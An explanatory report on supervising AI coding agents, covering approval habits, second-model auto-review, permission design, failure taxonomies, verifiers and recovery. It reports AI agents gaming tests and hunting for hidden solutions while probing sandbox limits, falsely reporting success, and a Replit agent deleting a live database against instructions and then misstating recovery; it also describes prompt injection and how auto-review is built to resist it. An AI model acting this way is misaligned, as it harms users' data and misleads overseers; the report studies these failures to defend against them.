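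Developers who carefully review their agents' code may not be more careful when approving the agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, published in November 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, from running destructive commands to reading secret files. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance.

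Thirty-six percent of respondents often approved access to the internet and connected tools without close review, more than for any other kind of action. Twenty-one percent often did the same for access to secret and other sensitive files. A code review would not reveal either kind of action, because reading a password, for example, leaves no trace in the code. Only 20 percent of respondents kept or checked logs of what their agents did.

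In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after they accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some developers may watch the agent's output instead of studying each request, but the survey could not test this.

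The sample does not represent developers in general. The researchers found 124 of the respondents through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and the other 79 through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Nearly two-thirds lived in the United States, and all were current users of coding agents. The researchers kept about a third of the 583 submissions and discarded 251 because people had answered suspiciously fast. The answers describe what people remember doing, which may differ from what they did. The 61 percent is not a rate of mistakes, because approving a familiar command without studying it can be sensible.

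Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy. Developers asked for more reliable work in 66 percent of the 175 usable answers, a clearer view of what the agent does and why in 35 percent, firm limits in 34 percent, and ways to undo mistakes in 19 percent. More than half of the answers included at least one of the last three. One developer wanted it to be "difficult for the agent to create a large, silent failure".

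Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, while those with around 750 sessions used it more than 40 percent of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

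Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The higher rate of interruption suggests that experienced users are paying attention. But users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. The figures don't show how often users stopped a dangerous action in time. People who dislike the product may also leave before their 750th session, so the comparison doesn't necessarily show how any one person changes.

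### Approval by a second model

Automatic approval can mean that nobody checks anything, or that another model does the checking. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, takes the second approach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. The agent may read and search files without a check. It may also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those changes later.
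2. Most other actions go to a second model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It does not receive tool results either, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.
3. A quick first check flags anything doubtful. Flagged actions get a slower check, in which the second model reasons about what the action would do and whether the user asked for it.
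4. If the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the person.

In Anthropic's early tests, this process wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17 percent) of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the action as dangerous but had treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

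Given the same dangerous commands as the paid testers in the experiment, the later version blocked 89 percent, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while they blocked only six that it had allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, instead of the 937 the model stopped alone. A tired person added almost nothing to the second model, though a careful reviewer who knew the project might add more. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

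Codex uses a second agent only for actions that would leave the sandbox. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe, agents took 10,000 actions:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no approval needed | 9,280 |
| Went to the second agent | 720 |
| Approved by the second agent | 713 |
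| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent asked a person | 3 |

If a person had to give approval, all 720 would have been interruptions. The other 9,280 didn't need approval because of the sandbox. In tests with invented cases of agents going too far, the second agent caught about 90 percent. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the second agent, and it never checks what happens inside the sandbox, so whatever the sandbox permits has to be safe without it. The coding company Cursor has a similar feature and reports that about 7 percent of chats lead to at least one interruption.

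Subagents complicate this arrangement, because a model that checks only the subagent would treat the orchestrator's assignment as the user's request. If the orchestrator misread the user, it could order a deletion the user didn't want, and the deletion would look authorized. In Claude Code, the second model checks the assignment when the orchestrator hands it over, and reviews the subagent's actions when the subagent returns its result.

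These systems also have to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded on average against the same models without a second model, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the protection auto mode adds. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation. Meanwhile, he is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

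That caution makes sense for anyone running many agents. If a company's agents attempt 100 dangerous actions in a year and the second model stops 89 percent, 11 still go ahead. If people reviewed the actions instead and did as badly as the paid testers, 86 would go ahead. Either way, the sandbox and the agents' credentials determine how much damage those actions can do.

### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

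In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argued that human oversight, as companies now practice it, weakens the people who provide it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents sometimes take wrong actions with costly or irreversible results. Nobody can test every possible sequence in advance, and the finished output does not reveal every mistake, so a person has to supervise while the agent works.
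2. To supervise well, the person needs sustained attention, a grasp of what the agent is doing, and knowledge of the subject.
3. Agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can follow, and constant requests for approval wear down attention.
4. People who hand over the work get less practice at it, so over time they also become worse at judging it.
5. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether people approve of what they do. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor agents whose plans are easy to approve, even when the plans are wrong.

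The more an agent can do, the less prepared its supervisor is for the rare case that needs intervention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

The third premise has the best support. The testers' refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds during a session, and software users approve nearly everything. The fourth is plausible but less certain for agents, because much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, people writing essays with AI, and personal accounts. Mitchell and colleagues present the fifth as a possible feedback loop and report no measured case of it in an agent.

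The first premise can be challenged in a different way. Agents do make damaging mistakes that tests miss, but that doesn't mean a person has to catch all of them as they happen. A narrower token would have kept PocketOS safe even if nobody had been watching. The more danger a sandbox removes, the less closely people need to watch the agent.

A common reply is that people can oversee an agent without approving every action. In its usage study, Anthropic argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters. A few well-timed interruptions could protect people more than hundreds of routine ones. This view is closer to that of Mitchell and colleagues than it sounds, because their remedies include setting fixed limits within which an agent may act alone, reviewing related changes as a batch, and requiring an explicit check before a consequential step.

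They disagree more about whether that is enough. Someone the agent consults once a week may no longer know the system well enough to answer. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also want people to do some of the work without AI, take breaks, and split long supervision jobs into shifts. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as people did to search engines, by arguing that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of an agent carrying out a plan.

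The experiment with testers supports part of each position. People refused more dangerous commands when they had seen few requests, so asking less often should help. But even then they refused only about one in six, so the requests also have to improve. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans and only 3 percent of its requests for permission. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people do push back on questions they can understand and care about.

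A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally planting a harmless but clearly wrong request, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this but warn that managers may use the results to grade employees.

### When an agent should have to ask

If agents are to ask less often, someone has to choose the actions that still need approval. Three properties of an action matter most:

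- **Reversibility:** whether someone can restore the earlier state completely, and soon enough for it to matter.
- **Reach:** which people, data and systems the action can affect, including through later actions that it makes possible.
- **Cost:** the most that could be lost if the action is wrong, counting every time the agent may repeat it.

An agent can act alone if the action is reversible, affects only the task's own files and accounts, and could not cost more than a limit set beforehand. If an action fails one of these tests, a second model should check that the user asked for it, and pass the decision to a person if this is unclear. If the action is irreversible and has wide reach or a high cost, a person should see what it will affect before approving that exact action. An agent should never be able to change its own limits.

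| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Possible cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the agent's own worktree | Yes, from the last commit | This task | Minutes of work | The agent |
| Email a customer | No | Someone outside the company | Small for one message, large for thousands | A person, or a preset rule for routine messages |
| Delete the production database | Only with a separate, working backup | Every customer | Possibly the company | A person, using a credential the agent does not have |
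| Change the agent's own permissions | On paper | Everything the agent does afterward | No clear limit | An administrator, outside the agent's session |

The edit is safe only under the conditions in the table. If the folder contains a day of uncommitted work, overwriting that work cannot be undone. In auto mode, the second model therefore also receives the project's state before it judges a command that could discard such work.

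The rule has to limit how many times an agent may repeat an action. For example, a shop might let an agent email a standard notice when a parcel ships, with fixed wording and at most one message per order, because a person would gain little by reading each one. A faulty loop could make the agent send that notice 5,000 times, so the harness has to enforce the limit. A person has to approve a reply to an angry customer, however, because the agent chooses the words and nobody can take them back.

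Whether deleting a database is dangerous depends on which database. An agent should be free to delete a test database it created an hour ago. But agents sometimes mistake shared data for test data, and an approval request containing only "delete database?" would not help a person notice the mistake. The request should include the database's name, the number of customers whose records it holds, and the date of the last working backup. Keeping the production credential away from the agent is safer still, because then the agent can't delete the production database even if someone approves the deletion by mistake.

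Requiring agents to ask before they take irreversible actions is practical because such actions seem to be rare. In almost a million tool calls that Anthropic sampled, about 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, though a model made that judgment and many agents in the sample were writing software, where most changes are easy to undo. At that rate, 20 agents that each take 500 actions in a day would take 80 irreversible actions out of 10,000. A person could review 80 properly, and fixed rules for routine messages would reduce the number.

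Teams have a reason to write down together what agents may do without asking. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, differences between people explained 27.6 percent of the variation in how much autonomy agents got, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1 percent. Without a shared rule, one developer might require approval for a deletion that a teammate would allow without it.

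The last row is the hardest case because a change of permissions looks harmless by itself but could remove the check on every later action, including the deletion of the database. The agent edits only one line in a settings file, which costs nothing and takes a second to undo, but the reach of that edit has to include everything it would allow. Claude Code's auto mode has a rule against such changes. A company should also keep the settings where the agent cannot write to them, so that the protection does not depend on a second model noticing the edit.

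## Finding errors and undoing them

Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do, but it can still make mistakes within those limits. It may change the wrong line in its own worktree, or refund an allowed amount to the wrong customer. Someone then has to notice the mistake, find where it began and repair whatever it affected.

### Six kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example in the online shop | Sign of trouble |
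|---|---|---|
| Failed action | The payment service rejects a refund | An error message |
| Success reported, nothing done | A text replacement finds no match | None, unless something checks the file |
| Wrong result that looks right | A refund includes shipping that the customer never paid for | None in the log |
| Outdated tool | A saved script expects prices in dollars, but the service now sends cents | Amounts a hundred times too high |
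| Conflict between agents | Two agents change the same line | A merge conflict, or a fault that appears only when both changes run |
| Error passed on | A subagent misstates the refund policy and the orchestrator relies on it | None at the point where the error began |

A failed action is the easiest kind of error to handle, because the agent sees the error message and can correct the call. Most other kinds can look like ordinary results to the agent.

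Ticket C in the earlier example, which corrects the phone number on the shop's receipts, can go wrong without any message. Suppose the receipt file contains "555 0142", with a space, and the agent runs:

```
sed -i 's/555-0142/555-0199/' receipt.txt
```

The command searches for the old number with a hyphen, finds nothing and leaves the text unchanged. It then ends with exit code 0, which signals that a program ran without an error. This is correct, since `sed` had no matches to replace, but the agent may tell the user that the number is fixed. A test that only checks whether receipts print will also pass.

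Xia and colleagues let their agent write an editing tool that warns about this. A check after the edit works with any tool:

```
grep '555-0199' receipt.txt
```

Unlike `sed`, `grep` returns a nonzero exit code when it finds no match, so the harness can detect the failure without calling the model. The harness can check other actions in the same way. After a refund, it can query the payment service to check whether the refund exists. After an upload, it can compare the size of the stored file with the original.

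### Taxonomies of failure in groups of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the first classification of such failures based on recorded runs. Six expert annotators helped develop its 14 labels using seven multi-agent systems, and a language model then applied the labels to 1,642 runs.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common failures |
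|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not recognizing when to stop, ignoring the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly, checking too little, stopping too early |

The percentages describe the failures the model found, and one run can contain several. They are a poor guide to current agents, because the study used older models that probably got stuck in loops more often. The verification failures depend less on the model. One of the systems, ChatDev, has agents play the roles in a software company, and its reviewing agents sometimes approved a program because it compiled. A chess program could pass that check without enforcing the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall purpose,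 ChatDev's success rate on a small set of programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points.

MAST labels apply to a whole run, so they don't show which step went wrong, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. That paper provides 289 cases in which experts labeled individual steps, and it allows for reasonable disagreement about where a failure began. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a small model that tries to find the faulty step automatically. It was trained on runs in which researchers had planted faults and runs they had replayed with a change. If correcting step 7 and rerunning the rest makes the task succeed, step 7 is a likely cause. Asking a language model to read the log is simpler but expensive for long runs, according to *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

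The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four ways handoffs between agents go wrong: missing data, references whose meaning drifts, corrupted content, and work that the receiving agent can't do. A reference drifts, for example, when one agent writes "cancel the second order" and the next agent has the orders listed in a different sequence.

More recent models still have trouble with each other's claims. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) identifies 20 kinds of failure in more than 2,500 recorded runs of agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6. Each agent had private files and credentials and acted for a different person or organization, such as a buyer or a seller.

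No agent in any of the runs fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, but they accepted what other agents said a file or website contained. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sources. Another agent claimed to have no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have reached the web through the shell. When an agent made a false claim like this, the rest of the group tended to accept it and stop trying.

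Some agents noticed a contradiction but did not act on it. When a merchant told a shopping agent that new stock would take 18 days, the agent noted that a warehouse record showed units available but still abandoned the purchase. Agents also falsely reported success. In a contract negotiation, one agent reported "Approved and filed", but the agent leading its side found no approval record in the expected place. Wrong claims were challenged only where the scenario had a built-in check, such as a program that compared two numerical results and rejected them because they differed.

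Automatic tagging did much of the classification, and the study shows which failures occur but not how often. Agents that work for one person can also usually see more of each other's files than the agents in the study could. But an orchestrator that receives only a subagent's report is in much the same position as those agents, so its operator should not assume that it will open the sources itself.

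### How errors accumulate

If each step has a probability *p* of being right, and steps fail independently, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all right) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will get all the steps of a 20-step task right about 67 percent of the time. If checks catch and repair nine in ten errors, the error rate per step falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the chance of getting all 20 steps right rises to about 96 percent. The difference grows with the length of the task.

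| Steps | No checks | Checks repair nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |

The formula assumes that every step has to be right, but real tasks often allow some mistakes. For example, a failed first search does no harm if the agent finds the file on the second attempt.

It also assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true of agents built on one model. Errors may cluster, because an agent that misreads the task will get many steps wrong for the same reason. Clustering can raise the share of tasks that are completely right, because the errors fall on fewer tasks, as with defects in saved tools.

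Dependence between the agent that does the work and the agent that checks it is more harmful. Suppose the checking agent normally misses one error in ten. Suppose also that half of the errors come from a gap in the model's knowledge, and that the checking agent runs the same model and misses all of those. It then misses 55 percent of all errors:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%

The error rate per step rises from 0.2 to 1.1 percent, and the chance that all 20 steps are right falls from 96 to about 80 percent. The one-half is invented, but the calculation shows why a checker's record on ordinary errors can be misleading.

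Where an error occurs also matters. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Google's study of agent teams found that an orchestrator can catch some errors of this kind. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each part can't replace checking the whole, because parts that work as designed can still interact badly. This happened with the shop's faulty price update in the earlier section, where both changes passed their own tests.

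### Four kinds of verifier

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | Untested cases, and answers that the agent copied or fitted to the tests |
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions | A statement that does not express what people wanted |
| Reviewing agent | Another model found nothing it judged to be wrong | Mistakes that both models make, and claims it did not trace to a source |
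| Human reviewer | A person found the result acceptable | Small errors in long records, and wrong answers from a plausible process |

Tests take so little compute that they can run on every change, but they do not show how the agent arrived at its answer. If a test expects a refund of $12.50 for order 1042, the agent can write code that returns $12.50 whenever the order number is 1042, or it can delete the test.

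Another shortcut is to find the finished solution. Many coding tasks for training and testing models come from the history of open-source projects, so the right answer is in a later version. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested how often models look for it, using 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each model attempted each task three times. Gui removed the later versions and blocked the network, so the agents could search but had nothing to find.

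Gui sorted the searches into three levels:

1. The agent looks for later commits in the project's visible history, or tries to download the fix.
2. It searches Git's internal storage for deleted commits.
3. It leaves the project and searches the rest of the disk for a newer copy or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of the sandbox.

Nearly every model made such attempts, and more models tended to make them on harder tasks. No model made any on two of the 20 tasks, which were both among the easiest by Gui's measure. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code's only flagged action on those ten was looking up installed packages for a task about a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. The same kind of lookup was Claude Opus 4.8's only flagged action in all 20 tasks. Gui did not test GPT or Qwen models.

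In one attempt to repair a Linux networking fault, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored with the project. It searched the internal storage, tried to contact the kernel's website and looked through the disk for another copy of the source code. When this failed, it wrote its own repair plan.

Cases like this, in which the model states its aim, are the strongest evidence in the study. Some of the commands Gui counted, such as listing installed libraries, can have innocent purposes. The agents also had read-only access and could not edit the code to test a repair, which may have encouraged them to look elsewhere. Because the searches could not succeed, the study can't be used to estimate how many passing results are false. But an analysis by Cursor, which Gui cites, found that one leading model had recovered the existing fix in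 most of its successful repairs on a public benchmark.

Agents building a new feature for a company usually have no finished solution to copy, but they can still see and change the tests. The company can keep some tests outside the agents' sandbox and run them on a copy of the finished code. It should also write several test cases for each rule, so that code that works only for order 1042 fails on order 1043.

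A proof checker leaves much less room for shortcuts, because it rejects any proof with an unjustified step. But it doesn't check whether the statement being proved covers everything people need. Suppose an agent proves that the shop's sorting function always returns products in alphabetical order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same products as the input. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. For most work, such as a reply to a customer, nobody can write such a statement.

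### Agents and people as reviewers

A reviewing agent can judge things that tests and proof checkers can't, such as whether a report answers the question, but it may favor work like its own. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six newer and older models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

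This preference matters most where quality depends on judgment. A model may overrate its own report and still detect that a program crashes. A reviewer model from a different company avoids direct self-preference, but the two models may still share tendencies. In Gui's study, models from several companies searched for answers with similar sequences of commands.

Adding reviewing agents can make the result worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which one agent gave up a correct view after the others criticized it. It is safer to have each agent record its judgment before it reads anyone else's, and to ask for evidence that a program can check. For example, instead of writing "the refund code looks correct", the reviewing agent could supply a test that requests the same refund twice.

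The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves reviewers less to inspect.

People reviewing an agent's work often rely on its trace, the record of its steps, explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether traces help people find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser.

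In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made an estimate instead. This happened to six participants, and only three of them noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers in 39 percent of cases with the flowchart, 52 percent with the text and 65 percent with the checklist. They used each format on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A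 flowchart may encourage this, because it can include a sensible step called "find the youth price" without showing that the agent guessed the price.

For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this with the trace alone.

| Average result | Trace alone | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
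| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist saved some time, but it barely changed accuracy and made people more confident when they were wrong. Its green checkmarks may be part of the problem, because they appeared even where the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met. A checkmark would be more useful if it appeared only after a separate check, such as a program that looked up the price on the aquarium's website.

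The third study had 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Its tasks involved finding information rather than writing code. The researchers also made the checklists by hand, and automatically generated ones might do worse. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people will find an agent's mistakes if they have a complete record of its work.

### Recovering from a refund that went wrong

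Suppose the online shop has charged 200 customers $5 too much for shipping. A manager approves refunds, and an orchestrator gives 50 orders to each of four subagents. For each order, the subagent requests the refund from the payment service, marks the order in the shop's database and emails the customer.

On order 1042, the payment service doesn't respond. The harness retries after one second, then after two more, then after four more, and stops after the fourth attempt. The growing pauses give an overloaded service time to recover. Retrying makes sense only for faults that may be temporary. If the service returns an error because the customer's card account is closed, the harness should not repeat the request.

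A retry limit has to cover the whole job. If the harness tries a call up to four times, the subagent runs the step up to four times, and the orchestrator starts up to four subagents for the job, one refund could go out 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times.

When a service doesn't answer, the harness can't tell whether the refund failed or whether it went through and the reply got lost. The request therefore has to be safe to repeat. Many payment services allow this by accepting a unique key with each request, such as "shipping-refund-1042". The service stores the key with the result of the first request. If the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result and sends no more money. The harness should build the key from the order number and the purpose of the refund, because if the model made up a new key for each attempt, the service could send the refund twice.

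Not every action can take such a key, but some are safe to repeat without one. Setting an order's status to "refunded" twice has the same effect as setting it once, whereas adding $5 to a customer's balance twice adds $10.

The harness also saves a checkpoint, a record from which the job can resume, after every ten orders. The checkpoint needs to include the list of finished orders, the agent's files and the conversation up to that point. If the harness restored the files but kept the later conversation, the agent would continue as if its lost changes still existed. After a crash, the subagent goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats at most ten orders. The keys prevent duplicate refunds, but the emails need their own protection, such as a list of messages already sent.

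Checkpoints also help people correct an agent. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to return to the step where an error occurred, change it and let the agent continue from there. With the aquarium tickets, a user could supply the correct youth price without making the agent repeat the whole search.

After 120 refunds, a program compares the total with the expected $600 and finds that it is $900. One subagent has refunded the full $15 shipping charge on 30 orders instead of the $5 overcharge. Those requests all succeeded, and $15 is a plausible refund, so neither error messages nor a quick look at the log would have revealed the problem.

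The shop now has to stop all four subagents, because the wording of the orchestrator's assignment may have caused the mistake and the others may repeat it. Closing the orchestrator isn't enough. Its subagents may keep running, and so may programs that they started in the background. Lesse (2026), in *The new set of problems for engineers to solve*, calls for a switch that monitoring software can trigger, which stops the whole system at once and cuts off its credentials. For the shop, this takes four steps:

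1. Cancel the credential that allows refunds, so that even a forgotten program cannot send more.
2. Stop the harness from starting new agents or scheduled jobs.
3. End all running agents and their programs.
4. Ask the payment service which refunds went through, including any that were in progress.

The last step matters because a refund can finish after the agent that requested it has stopped. The investigators also need logs that the agents could not alter, which Lesse recommends. Lesse considers deciding when to stop the agents the hardest part, since persistence in pursuing a legitimate goal can look like an attack. An agent that keeps trying to reach a blocked address may be attacking or may only be trying to finish its task. For work like the refunds, a mistaken pause does little harm, so the shop can stop the agents on weak evidence. A pause in the middle of moving a database could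 do more harm, so there the agents should stop at the next safe checkpoint.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. For code, this usually means going back to an earlier commit. In a live database, it can destroy good data along with bad. If the refunds began at nine and the shop restored its nine o'clock copy at eleven, it would lose every order placed in between. The shop should instead use its log to reverse only the faulty subagent's entries. If the log is incomplete, it can load the old copy into a separate database and compare it with the live one.

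A rollback can't retrieve the money or the emails, so the shop needs compensating actions, which are new steps that make up for the effects of earlier ones. It could let the 30 customers keep the extra $10 each, at a cost of $300, and send a correction to anyone who received a confusing email. Compensation is rarely complete, since customers will remember the first message. The job would have been easier to repair if the agents had prepared all 200 refunds and used a program to check the total before sending any money or emails.

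A person has to decide whether to reclaim the $10. The message "Refund job paused. Continue?" would leave that person to reconstruct the whole morning. A better one contains:

- **Intended result:** a refund of $5 for each of 200 customers
- **Actual result:** 120 refunds, of which 30 were for $15
- **Evidence:** the payment service's records and the wording of the subagent's assignment
- **Current state:** all agents stopped, refund credential canceled, no refunds in progress
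- **Options:** accept the $300 loss and finish the other 80 at $5, or contact the 30 customers first

The reviewer should also be able to suggest an alternative when the agent asks for approval, not just accept or refuse. Four participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted this option. A reviewer can make only so many decisions an hour, so the harness should combine the 30 wrong refunds into one request.

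The pause also has to last until the person answers. In a software-release scenario that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but another agent released the code anyway. The security agent could send a warning but could not stop the release. A release system that refuses any package with an unresolved block would have prevented this.

### Two deleted databases

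In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent said a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

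Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Separating them would have prevented the loss, because the agent's command would have reached only a test copy. Replit also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin had asked the agent for much the same restriction, but the software did not enforce it.

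If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement about the rollback, a short outage could have become a permanent loss. People should therefore be able to find recovery instructions without asking the agent, and a person or a separate program should check which backups exist. The agent also said it had acted out of panic. Lemkin could not verify that, but the database's log could at least show which command ran and when.

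PocketOS, the car rental software company, lost its backups along with its database in April 2026. A copy with a different provider, under a credential that no agent could reach, would have protected it even without a narrower token or a delay before deletion. With a nightly copy, a company that loses its database at six in the evening would still lose most of a day's bookings, so a car rental business would also want a continuous record of changes.

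A checkpoint of the agent's own work would not have helped either company, because the data they lost was in a live database outside the agent's files. A limit on retries would also have failed, because a single command caused the loss. A company can test whether its backups would help by restoring one to a spare server every month, timing the restore, and checking that yesterday's orders are there.
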